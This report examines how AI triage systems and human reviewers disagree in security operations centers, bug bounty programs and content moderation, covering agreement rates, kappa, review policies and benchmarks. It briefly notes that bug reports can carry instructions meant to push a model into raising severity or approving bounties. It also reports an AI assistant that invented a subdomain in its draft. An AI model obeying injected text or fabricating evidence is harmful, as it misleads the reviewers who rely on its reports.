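# Disagreements between automated triage systems and human reviewers in security workflows

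## How machines and people share triage, and how disagreement is measured

Triage is the first sorting of incoming items into those to act on and those to dismiss. Software does a growing share of this work in computer security and online moderation. A security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for intruders, triages alerts from detection tools. A bug bounty program, which pays outside researchers to report flaws in a company's products, triages those reports. A social media platform triages posts that may break its rules. In each setting, software classifies many items as malicious or benign, valid or invalid, or violating or allowed. A human reviewer (an analyst, a bug bounty triager or a content moderator) classifies some of the same items or checks the software's classifications.

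An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the machine's verdict with a different one. Organizations count overrides and agreements to judge how far they can trust the machine, and the count matters more as the machine's share of the work grows. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI agents (language models that can query other systems as they work) handled close to 50% of the reports on HackerOne, a leading bug bounty platform. According to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), AI did about half of all content review by June at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

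### A security alert

Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes how its own SOC handles alerts. When someone signs in to a cloud service from an unfamiliar internet address and triggers a detection rule, software first runs up to 16 fixed database queries to check whether the address belongs to the company. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours through Okta, a sign-in service. A match closes the alert immediately, without using a language model.

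If the queries find nothing, the software gathers context from more than 20 data sources, such as the user's job, usual locations and other recent alerts. An AI agent reads the result and returns a verdict of true positive or false positive, with high or low confidence. A high-confidence false positive closes the alert. Any other verdict opens a case, and specialized agents add findings about, for example, a macOS laptop or an Amazon cloud account. Elastic does not let these agents give a verdict, so that one agent's interpretation does not bias the final one. A last agent reads the whole case and gives the final verdict, and a high-confidence false positive again closes the case. An analyst reviews the remaining cases and decides whether to act, close or escalate.

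An alert can be auto-closed, meaning dismissed without human review, at three points. Any agreement rate that a company calculates from the cases its analysts closed excludes these alerts.

### A bug bounty report

HackerOne also puts AI before human reviewers, according to its *Hai Triage*. The AI filters out duplicate and out-of-scope reports at intake, and analysts then verify and reproduce the vulnerabilities. Lee writes that agents now close clear-cut reports outright, but a comment from the researcher sends a closed report back to a person.

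Some customers add a second layer of triage. *Agents vs. agents* follows a report through the layer Elastic added to its bug bounty program on HackerOne. Only reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation enter this layer. A language model then works through eight stages, from summarizing the claim to recommending what to do with it. Elastic considers the most important stage to be identifying the realistic attacker and determining whether the flaw gives that attacker anything they do not already have. Another stage scores severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale.

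A separate AI review scores the same report before it has access to the first score, then returns "agree", "adjust" or "disagree". If the result is "disagree", the process stops and a security engineer receives both assessments. For about 30% of reports, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a disposable virtual machine. The results go into an internal comment, and a person makes the final decision.

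The second machine here works under something like blind review, in which the reviewer decides before seeing the machine's verdict, but the engineer reads the machine's analysis first. Severity assessment follows the same order as the engineer's review at another platform, YesWeHack, whose *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* describes AI signals of high or low severity as a starting point for experts, who then go through the score metric by metric.

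### A reported post

When a user reports a post to Meta and the company's software can analyze the content by itself, the software either acts on the post or takes no action. Harder posts go into a queue for human review, which the software orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta then trains the software on the reviewers' decisions. People still make what Meta (2026) calls the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts the company has disabled.

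Statements of reasons filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act partly show how platforms divide moderation between machines and people. Platforms must file one when they remove or restrict content, and must record whether automated tools detected the content and made the decision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analyzed 439 million statements from eight platforms, covering September 2023 to January 2024, and found that machines enforced the vast majority of decisions. The platforms' self-reports are not always reliable. X declared all its moderation manual, although it mentioned automated tools in its own transparency reports. The statements also cover only removals and restrictions, so they omit posts that a machine wrongly left up.

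### What the two can disagree about

The most obvious disagreement is over the verdict, as when the machine labels an alert malicious and the analyst closes it as benign. But a machine and a human triager who both accept a bug report can still differ widely on its severity, and therefore on its reward, because bounty programs tie rewards to severity.

A post's place in the review queue is the counterpart of severity. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists waiting time for review among the reasons people see harmful posts. If a machine ranks such a post too low, the delay does harm even if a reviewer removes the post immediately after opening it, and the record will contain no conflicting verdicts.

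Analysts can also accept a system's verdict without keeping its recommended action, and vice versa. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) put a language-model assistant into a university's SOC and compared its draft reports with the reports six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept the assistant's verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommended action on 69%, but these were not all the same tickets. In two cases, the analyst agreed that the alert was malicious but deleted the recommendation because the response had already happened.

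The assistant answered "uncertain" on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about a tunneling service that students on this network ordinarily run. The analysts knew that, but the assistant could not have learned it from its tools. Whether an "uncertain" answer from one side counts as disagreement is partly a matter of definition. The two sides agree on 67% of tickets if every mismatch counts, and on about 90% (60 of 67) if only tickets that both labeled "malicious" or "benign" are included.

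Other systems record uncertainty differently. Elastic's SOC agents must classify each alert as a true or false positive and can indicate uncertainty only in accompanying fields, such as confidence. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents for SOC alerts that groups "undetermined" alerts with those needing no action. Comparing agreement rates across such systems means little without knowing how each one handled uncertain alerts.

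### Why the direction matters

A false alarm is a harmless item that the machine flags as harmful. Investigating one by hand takes about 30 minutes for an alert at Elastic, and 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time for a bug report, after which the reviewer corrects the error. When the machine dismisses a harmful item, called a missed threat, often nobody opens the alert and the intruder carries on. Elastic says that AI-assisted attackers now get from first access to stolen data in hours, which used to take days. Wei and colleagues built their system around this difference between the two errors, so it escalates an alert if any one of its checks does.

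A triage system can tolerate only so many false alarms. A SOC may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of them real attacks, and analysts worn down by false alarms start to overlook the real ones. In content moderation, a false alarm that leads to removal also harms the person whose post is taken down. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints Meta employees made to the *Guardian* that the AI takes down posts it should leave alone and that users find it harder than before to have the error fixed.

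### Agreement rate, base rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the machine and the reviewer reach the same verdict. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are real threats, valid reports or real violations. When real threats are rare, a machine and a reviewer that both dismiss nearly everything will agree nearly all the time.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 20 are malicious (a base rate of 2%), and a reviewer escalates exactly those 20. Machine A dismisses everything, so it matches the reviewer on the 980 benign alerts, an agreement rate of 98%. Machine B escalates 18 of the 20 malicious alerts along with 42 benign ones. It matches the reviewer on those 18 and on the 938 benign alerts it dismisses, an agreement rate of 95.6% (956 of 1,000). Machine A has the higher agreement rate even though it misses every malicious alert.

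The problem is visible in each machine's recall, the share of real threats that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real threats. Machine B has a recall of 18/20, or 90%, and a precision of 18/60, or 30%. Machine A has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it flags nothing.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for the agreement that chance would produce:

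kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each party escalated at its overall rate but picked the alerts at random. The reviewer escalates 2% of alerts and machine B 6%, so by chance both would escalate 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012 of alerts and both would dismiss 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.9212. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9224. Observed agreement is 0.956, so kappa is (0.956 − 0.9224) / (1 − 0.9224), or about 0.43. For machine A, chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 98%, so kappa is 0.

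| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 0 | 60 |
| Malicious alerts among them | 0 | 18 |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 30% |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 95.6% |
| Chance agreement | 98% | 92.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The verdict counts from the university SOC give a kappa of roughly 0.50. However, kappa does not show the direction of disagreement. It would still be 0.43 if the machine had escalated the 20 alerts and the reviewer the 60, so it cannot replace a count of missed threats.

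Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, asked language models to sort publicly disclosed HackerOne reports into valid and invalid. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the recorded outcome 82% of the time but caught only 28% of the invalid reports. Because 86% of the 9,942 reports in the collection were valid, a program that accepted every report would have agreed with the recorded outcomes more often. The published figures imply that GPT-5's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about 0.2.

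Disclosed reports are also unrepresentative of the reports a program receives. Elastic's pipeline rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If 70% of a program's incoming reports were invalid, a model that recognized valid and invalid reports at the same rates as GPT-5 would agree with reviewers only about 47% of the time.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Machine B's recall and precision were easy to compute because we assumed in the example that the reviewer was always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a machine that agrees with them may share those mistakes. Elastic reports that the accuracy of its SOC agents rose from 60% to 92%. It measured accuracy by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst chose when closing the case, so the figure is an agreement rate.

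Elastic changed much of the context its agents receive, including analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases under the same rule, and it instructs one agent to treat those reasons as the truth. Agents set up this way will pick up analysts' habitual errors along with their knowledge, and both raise the score. Analysts can also read the AI's summary before they choose, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, may raise the score further. Banstola and colleagues note the same limitation in their own study, since analysts who had worked with the assistant's reasoning were not independent judges of it.

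Decisions that people made without the machine avoid that difficulty, but they have their own biases. When Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical bug reports with different outcomes, the reporter with the higher reputation tended to get the more favorable outcome.

When an automated system and a human reviewer disagree, determining who was right requires adjudication, meaning further evidence or another decision-maker. Accuracy claims are hard to interpret without it. In a statement to the *Guardian*, quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta said that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, but it did not specify who judged what counted as a mistake.

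A panel of experts can re-judge a sample of items, preferably blind. But outsiders may lack local knowledge, and a panel unaware of the students' tunnels might well have agreed with the assistant. Bug reports allow a firmer test because someone can try to reproduce the bug. In Elastic's program, about half of these attempts confirm the finding. Attempts often fail because the researcher tested an old, unpatched version. Reports rejected at analysis never reach this step, so reproduction there checks the machine's acceptances but hardly ever its rejections.

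Appeals bring dismissed bug reports and removed posts back for review because the researcher or user has a reason to object. An intruder has no reason to object when the SOC closes an alert, and neither does the author of a harmful post that stays up. Evidence of those errors tends to come from later incidents, when investigators trace a breach back to an alert that somebody ignored or closed, and the original verdict stands if nobody discovers the attack.

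Random sampling can reach items that nobody flagged. Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content from a sample of what users view, which includes posts that its systems never detected and no one reported. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one, so the estimate measures how much violating content people see but gives little information about how many posts break the rules.

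## Three views of what a disagreement means

Few teams have time to adjudicate every disagreement, so they need a default for the cases that nobody will investigate further. Teams use one of three defaults. The first treats the reviewer's decision as the standard and a machine verdict that differs from it as an error to correct. The second lets the machine's dismissals stand so that reviewers can spend their time elsewhere. The third treats neither side as the standard and stops the case until evidence settles it. Most people who hold these views build or run triage systems, and they use the views to justify how a system is designed.

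### The reviewer's decision is the standard

The first argument for this view is that a person must be accountable to the researcher whose report a company rejects, or to the customers whose data an intruder takes, because software cannot be. Elastic's bug bounty team therefore leaves every external action to a person, such as replying to the researcher or escalating to the product team. The rule is also a security measure, because strangers write the reports and can include instructions meant to make the language model raise a severity score or approve a bounty. Since a person must approve each action, a manipulated model cannot act on its own. Elastic argues that the AI's accuracy therefore affects efficiency, not safety, because a wrong recommendation only wastes some of the reviewer's time.

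The other premise is local knowledge. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed SOC staff, who attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that are technically correct but explained by legitimate activity in the organization. For instance, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine where the company keeps it because an old system depends on it, but an outsider couldn't learn that reason from the alert alone.

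Bug reports raise the same difficulty. Several Elastic features send requests to other servers by design, and researchers report this as server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests. Elastic counts such a request as a flaw only if it bypasses a security control or a user without the right privileges can trigger it. Its security team built up such rules over years of triage, and a general-purpose language model does not come with them.

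If people are responsible and know the local facts, a disagreement most likely means that the machine lacked information the reviewer had. The sensible response is to find that information and supply it. Elastic's SOC works this way. Analysts must pick a reason when they close a case, and they can tick a box marked "AI Incorrect?" and explain what went wrong. Elastic describes no matching box for an analyst's mistake. An agent then reads 30 days of these records for the same detection rule and treats the analysts' reasons as the truth.

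A defender of this view only needs to believe that the analyst's decision is the best standard available when nobody will adjudicate the disagreement, even if analysts are sometimes wrong.

### The machine's dismissals should stand

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, argues for the opposite default in triaging emails that employees report as possible phishing. Bono works at Microsoft, whose agent does this triage. Large companies receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most of the emails are harmless (about 88% in Bono's sample). Analysts have limited time, and reviewing harmless emails takes it away from real threats. Bono adds that rechecking the agent's dismissals achieves little, because analysts who could see its benign verdicts in a randomized trial tended to agree with them, even when the verdicts were wrong.

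Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails the agent judges malicious and let the agent resolve the rest, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol.

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 reported emails shows how strong the argument is. Suppose 120 are malicious and the agent has 80% recall and 80% precision, roughly what Bono says Microsoft measures internally. The agent flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious, and dismisses 880, of which 24 are malicious. An analyst who opens a flagged email has an 80% chance of encountering a threat, compared with less than 3% for a dismissed email, where the analyst may also fail to recognize it. The argument gets stronger as the agent's recall rises and weaker as the share of malicious emails rises, because there are then fewer harmless emails to skip.

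Human error also supports the argument. Microsoft's documentation for the agent lists inconsistent triage decisions among the problems the agent addresses. Elastic's bug bounty team leaves the final decision to people, but it thinks the largest source of wrong triage, by humans and AI alike, is accepting the report's own account of how serious the flaw is. A second reader who also makes mistakes may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

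Content moderation has a similar practice. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company uses language models to take posts out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rules, so that reviewers can focus on posts that are more likely to break them.

The protocol leaves 24 malicious emails in the dismissed pile, where no analyst will look for them. They make up a fifth of all the threats in the batch. Bono replies that analysts would miss many of them anyway. But that observation comes from analysts who could see the agent's verdict, so it could equally support keeping the review and hiding the verdict.

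### Evidence should settle it

In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a triage system with the motto "No evidence, no verdict" at the software company Splunk. It is made up of AI "skills", which are written instructions and product knowledge that a language model uses.

Nitu starts from the view that neither agreement nor confidence shows that a verdict is correct. When someone asks whether the system has 99% confidence, Nitu asks what the number would measure. It could be how often the system agrees with a human reviewer, how often its verdicts are correct on a test set with known answers, how complete the evidence is, or how the model rates its own answer. One of these can be high while another is low, and only the test-set result measures accuracy.

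The next premise is that a verdict on a bug report consists of checkable claims. Calling a report a duplicate means claiming that it has the same root cause as an earlier one and affects the same operation. Saying that the product behaves as designed means claiming a match with its documentation, source code, configuration or observed behavior. Nitu therefore requires positive proof for dismissals as well as for confirmed flaws. Without that rule, a lack of evidence tends to lead to rejection, because rejecting a report is the easiest way to finish with it.

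So when two competent reviewers reach different verdicts, at least one has gone beyond the evidence or overlooked some of it, and choosing between them by rank would hide the mistake. For code checks, Nitu has two AI reviewers work separately and compares their findings only after both finish. If they still disagree or proof is missing, the system posts no verdict and sends the case to a person. Elastic has a similar stopping rule for its second AI review. It also values reproducing the attack, because that replaces an ambiguous judgment with a yes or no.

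Nitu's rule applies to two machines. It extends naturally to a machine and a person, since the ticket shows the reviewer the evidence and its gaps as well as the verdict. But the reviewer can change that verdict, and Nitu describes no evidence gate for a reviewer who does. A strict version of the view would require the same proof from the reviewer as from the machine.

This view also takes a lot of time to apply. Nitu used to spend two or three hours triaging one report by hand, and even with the AI doing most of the work, Nitu limits each session to three tickets. A SOC that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day cannot examine them at that pace. Stopping to gather more evidence also carries a different risk in a SOC, because a suspicious login may belong to an intruder who is already copying files, whereas a bug report can usually wait a day.

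### Verdicts that express risk tolerance

All three arguments are easiest to follow when a verdict can be factually right or wrong. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) argue that many SOC verdicts have no such factual answer. Their system learns from the dismiss-or-escalate decisions of analysts at a large enterprise. They think those decisions reflect what that enterprise wants to protect and how much risk it accepts, rather than a universal truth. Two analysts can legitimately give the same alert different verdicts because their contexts or standards differ, so Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent verdicts as diverging standards rather than noise in the data.

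The standards also change over time, so analysts can reach different verdicts on the same alert without either verdict being a mistake when it was made. An alert about an internet address that attackers use may deserve escalation today, but analysts can dismiss the same alert once the company's firewall blocks that address.

Two people can agree on every fact about the outdated Java installation and still disagree about whether it is worth an analyst's afternoon, which complicates Nitu's position. More evidence will not resolve their disagreement, so somebody with authority has to decide how much risk the organization will take. That seems to favor using the reviewer's decision as the standard, but a single analyst's decision may not be the organization's. Chen and colleagues want to merge individual analysts' standards into one.

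Their own design shows a limit of their argument. REFINE will deploy a set of instructions only if those instructions dismiss none of the alerts in its training sample that analysts escalated, and the stated purpose of this rule is to avoid missing an ongoing intrusion. Whether an intruder is in the network is a matter of fact that does not depend on the organization's appetite for risk. If analysts wrongly dismissed an attack, a system that matches their decisions perfectly will also dismiss similar attacks.

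A disagreement can be about what happened or about what is worth acting on. The first kind needs evidence, and the second needs a policy decision. If a record contains only the two conflicting verdicts, readers cannot tell from it which kind of disagreement occurred.

### One organization, several views

Few organizations apply a single default to everything. Elastic's bug bounty team says it is not comfortable with AI closing reports on its own, yet the company's security product lets customers automatically close alerts that its AI classifies as false positives with high confidence. Volume probably explains much of the difference. The bounty program received about 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, or roughly eight a day, which is few enough for people to read.

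The feature that closes those alerts is meant to be used under one view at first and another later. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* advises customers to start with automatic closing switched off and compare the AI's classifications with what their analysts would have decided. Once the two match reliably, customers can switch on automatic closing for high-confidence false positives, one detection rule at a time. The reviewer's decision is the standard until the AI reliably matches it, and after that the AI's dismissals stand. But once analysts stop reviewing those alerts, routine review no longer produces the disagreements that would reveal a later change in the analysts' standards or the attackers' methods. Elastic does tell customers to monitor missed threats more closely than queue length.

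Microsoft's agent closes the alerts it considers false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst, as Bono recommends. Analysts can change any classification, and for email alerts they can also choose to have the agent learn from the change. The software first checks this feedback against earlier feedback and flags any conflict. A reviewer's correction therefore changes the record immediately but doesn't automatically become the standard for later cases.

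Meta divides the work between AI and people by the consequences of a decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current enforcement. AI then leads ordinary enforcement, while people keep the highest-risk decisions. The most experienced reviewers thus help set the standard for the AI, which may then replace the judgment of less experienced reviewers.

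### The questions that divide the views

Who is right when the two sides disagree matters more than how often they disagree. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of items and a machine on 92%, each item has only two possible verdicts, and the two disagree on 9% of items. Exactly one side is right in each dispute, so the reviewer must be right in disputes over 6% of all items and the machine in disputes over 3%. A team that treated every disagreement as a machine error would therefore teach the machine the wrong answer in a third of disputes. Defenders of the reviewer's decision need the reviewer to be right in a large majority of disputes. Bono's position depends on the narrower claim that reviewers who reopen dismissed items seldom find a real threat. If neither side is reliably right, the case for stopping to gather evidence is stronger.

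Reviewers may not judge independently once they have read the machine's analysis. Elastic's claim that AI errors only reduce efficiency depends on reviewers noticing those errors, while Bono's claim that rechecking adds little depends on reviewers often missing them. Both could be true of different teams or different layouts of the same screen, and the result might differ under blind review. Nitu's two AI reviewers may not be independent of each other either, since they may be separate passes of one model, which could make the same mistake twice.

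Under every view, a large SOC or platform has to decide which dismissals are safe without review, because it can't have a person examine everything. The decision depends on the base rate, the machine's recall, the harm a missed threat would do, and whether the misses are scattered or concentrated under one rule or in one kind of attack. Past performance is a weaker guide if attackers learn what the machine dismisses and imitate it, a possibility that Chen and colleagues leave outside the scope of their work.

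The last question is whether either side can learn from records of disagreements. Elastic's feedback loop depends on analysts' closing notes containing the reasons for their decisions, but the notes may often lack them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that 12 analysts at one SOC were usually right about alarms but seldom explained them correctly. A machine that learns from such notes may learn the wrong reason for a right verdict, then misjudge another alert by applying that reason. The finding is also a problem for a rule that requires evidence before any verdict, because an analyst who is right but cannot say why would fail that requirement.

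## Security operations: how often verdicts differ and who is right

Banstola and colleagues recorded in detail how often their assistant and the analysts disagreed in live work. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork, and the team built the assistant to follow the routine they learned there. It searches the SOC's logs for the device involved in an alert and looks up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, which record addresses and files linked to attacks. It then traces the device to its owner and drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst keeps, edits or discards the draft and closes the ticket.

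The 108 tickets date from April 29 to July 31, 2026. Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text on 98 of them (91%), but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. They seem to have valued the draft mainly for its investigation and to have made the judgment themselves. Even on the 34 tickets where they deleted the recommended action, the median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 94%, compared with 97% on the rest.

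| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The analyst and the assistant gave different verdicts on 36 tickets, and on 34 of those the analyst filed the less serious verdict. On the other two, the assistant called the alert uncertain and the analyst called it malicious. No analyst added an action that the assistant had not proposed.

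The top row of the table matters most for safety, and it contains no disagreements. The assistant labeled 38 alerts benign, and analysts closed all of them as benign. The assistant may have been right each time, or the analysts may have accepted some wrong dismissals; the ticket records don't show which. The sample is also so small that even if an outside expert confirmed all 38 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%.

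### What the analysts knew about tunnels

A Cloudflare tunnel makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet through Cloudflare's servers. The detection rule behind 15 of the disagreements fires when a device connects to a hostname that follows the default pattern for these tunnels. Devices send the hostname unencrypted at the start of a connection, so the SOC can see it even when the rest of the traffic is encrypted. An alert about a student's hobby project may therefore look the same as an alert about an intruder's tunnel.

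The two cases differ in their base rate, the proportion of these alerts that are malicious. Suppose that students on one network start 99 tunnels for every tunnel an intruder starts. Then 1% of these alerts are malicious. At a bank where employees have no reason to run tunnels, the same alert could easily be the start of a serious incident. The assistant didn't have that proportion, which Banstola and colleagues call "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". A prior is the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. "Uncertain" was a reasonable answer given the information the assistant had.

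These 15 tickets make up 42% of the differences in verdict. Without them, the agreement rate would be 77% (72 of 93). Analysts could edit the assistant's instructions, and adding a sentence about student tunnels might have removed most of this disagreement. The base rate justifies the analysts' closures only as a general policy, but it does not show that a student ran each of the 15 tunnels. An intruder who chose the same service might well have received the same benign verdict.

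### The seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, one verdict was malicious and the other benign, and in every case the assistant's was the malicious one. Reviewers also changed much of the assistant's text on these tickets, where the median similarity between draft and filed report fell to 68%.

The researchers count one of the seven as a clear error by the assistant. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless public service that tells visitors their internet address. The rule flags these lookups because infostealers, malware that steals passwords and other data, use the same services. The alert linked to the record of one known infostealer as background documentation. The assistant found no matching process on the computer, but its draft named that malware as though the computer were infected.

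The researchers consider the other six to be judgment calls, and five of them depended on how much a clean reputation should count against a match with an attack signature. In four of those five, traffic came from addresses belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services, and its content matched signatures for command and control, the channel an attacker uses to direct malware. No reputation service had flagged the addresses, but the assistant still called the traffic malicious. The analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

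The firewall's block meant that the analysts didn't need to respond, but the assistant was judging whether the traffic was malicious. Blocked traffic is still an attack if an attacker sent it. A verdict such as "malicious, blocked" might have satisfied both sides. The SOC's records suggest that its analysts didn't treat blocked traffic consistently. On another ticket, they gave dropped traffic as a reason for deleting a recommendation but kept the malicious verdict. The details of the alerts may have differed, but the choice between "benign" and "malicious, no action needed" seems to be at least partly habit.

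Comparing verdicts also misses errors inside a report. On one tunnel ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious subdomain that it had made up in the right format. The name appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result, and the analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the name came from. Banstola and colleagues take the catch as a sign that analysts stayed alert. It gives that view some support, but analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and one caught fabrication is weak evidence of how many went unnoticed.

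### How far the university study reaches

Analysts chose whether to use the assistant, so the 108 tickets are not a random sample of the SOC's alerts. They may have brought it the tickets they expected it to handle well. Three of the six analysts closed 100 of the tickets, and managers had given access only to experienced staff, who probably caught errors more easily. The researchers also changed the assistant four weeks into the study, adding screenshots of the web pages behind each lookup because analysts did not trust the same facts in text. Use rose from almost nothing to 65% of the SOC's tickets in the final week.

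Nobody re-judged the tickets independently. The researchers who sorted the seven conflicts into one error and six judgment calls had also built the assistant, and they suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets. Without that check, the study shows how often experienced analysts changed the assistant's verdict, and often why, but not how often they were right. The analysts were probably right about the tunnel tickets and the infostealer case, but either side could be right about the blocked traffic.

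### Why Elastic's agreement rose

Elastic's agreement rate started below the university's but ended above it. When the rate was about 60%, analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than triaging the case by hand. Elastic raised the rate to 92% without switching models, by changing what the agents received before they gave a verdict.

Some of the new context came from the engineers who write the detection rules. They attach an investigation guide to a rule, and the investigating agent follows that guide before any general instructions. Other context came from Workday, the company's personnel system, which shows whether a user joined in the past 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk group such as the help desk. The agents also received the analysts' notes on earlier cases.

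Those notes could have given the university's assistant the local facts it lacked. After analysts had closed a few tunnel alerts with a note about students, an agent that read the notes would probably have stopped marking such alerts "uncertain". Both organizations' experience supports the idea that many disagreements arise because the machine lacks local facts, and that supplying those facts resolves the disagreements.

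Giving an agent a record of past verdicts can raise its agreement with analysts without improving detection. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that learned to always answer "false positive" for this rule would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss the other two alerts.

Analysts could already see the AI's summary when they chose a closing reason, and Elastic has since made it easier to agree. It added a Slack button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct" that fills in the closing notes and closes the case in one click. The button came after the changes Elastic credits for the rise, so it may not have influenced the 92%, but it could inflate later figures.

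The company does not say how many cases the 92% is based on, or whether the other 8% were needless escalations or missed attacks.

### What other SOCs report

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners from a wider range of organizations. Kohgadai is director of product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs and hired the research firm ViB to run the survey. 40% of respondents run AI in their SOC, so the questions about agreement apply to roughly 100 people.

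Of these AI users, 30% said the AI reaches the same verdict as an experienced analyst would at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put the rate at 70 to 89%, and 22% at 50 to 69%. The remaining 4% do not measure agreement. Elastic's figure would fall in the top band and the university's in the bottom one, although the university's depends on counting "uncertain" as a mismatch.

With only about 100 respondents, the 30% figure would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points even if ViB had drawn them at random. Respondents could also answer with an estimate, and basing it on a dashboard like Elastic's, a monthly spot check or a general impression could produce quite different numbers for the same system.

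The answers about validation help explain what the agreement figures rest on. Respondents could name more than one practice:

| How AI users check the AI's verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every verdict before closure | 57% |
| Senior analysts spot-check a sample | 40% |
| The team tests verdicts on labeled data or staged attacks | 32% |
| The team relies on accuracy figures from the vendor | 19% |
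| No formal process | 5% |

Only the practice in the third row compares verdicts with known answers, and about a third of these teams use it. Most of the others cannot tell whether an AI is right or is making the same mistakes as their analysts. A vendor also has a commercial interest in these results, but some of them are unfavorable to AI. Nearly a third of the users who reported barriers to adoption named accuracy, and no respondent lets AI act without supervision in every case.

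### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test an automated system against a record of what happened instead of an analyst's verdict. They stage attacks on a network, log which traffic belongs to the attacks, and check whether the system can tell the resulting alerts from false alarms.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called SIABench, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They ran two common intrusion detectors, Snort and Suricata, on recorded network traffic from two public research collections, which gave them 135 alerts, 55 of them real attacks. Each model received an alert, a recording of the surrounding traffic and the tools to analyze it, and had to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

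OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 98 of the 100 alerts from one collection and 34 of the 35 from the other. It recognized all 80 harmless alerts but missed three of the 55 attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only one attack but mistook seven harmless alerts for attacks. The small model GPT-4o mini made that mistake on 34 harmless alerts. The test dates from March 2026, and their developers have since replaced all three models.

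GPT-5's scores on SIABench are higher than either agreement rate from a live SOC, but the benchmark leaves out much of what caused disagreement there. The correct answers depend on the traffic, so a model doesn't need to know about students or job titles. Nobody has to decide whether a blocked attack counts as malicious. The model also gets the relevant evidence with the alert, whereas an analyst usually has to find it.

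### When the machine has to find the evidence

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes ALERT-BENCH, a test that gives an agent a single alert and lets it search four days of logs from a simulated company network. The test contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The researchers ran five common agent designs on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

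The best of the five designs dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), and the worst dismissed 70.2%. But the best design raised almost no false alarms, and its published scores imply that it gave the right verdict on about 93% of all alerts, very close to Elastic's 92%. A figure of 92% therefore cannot, on its own, rule out a very high rate of missed threats. Elastic's agents may miss attacks at a different rate, because the models, the data and the standard of truth all differ.

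Most of these agents handled empty search results badly. One widely used design, ReAct, has the model choose each search after reading the result of the previous one. It dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Treating it as proof that nothing happened looks like good practice because most alerts are harmless, so the answer is usually right.

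Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the model generated questions about its verdict, answered them and then reconsidered. This changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. Asking the same model to reconsider with its earlier reasoning still in context is therefore a poor way to settle a disagreement.

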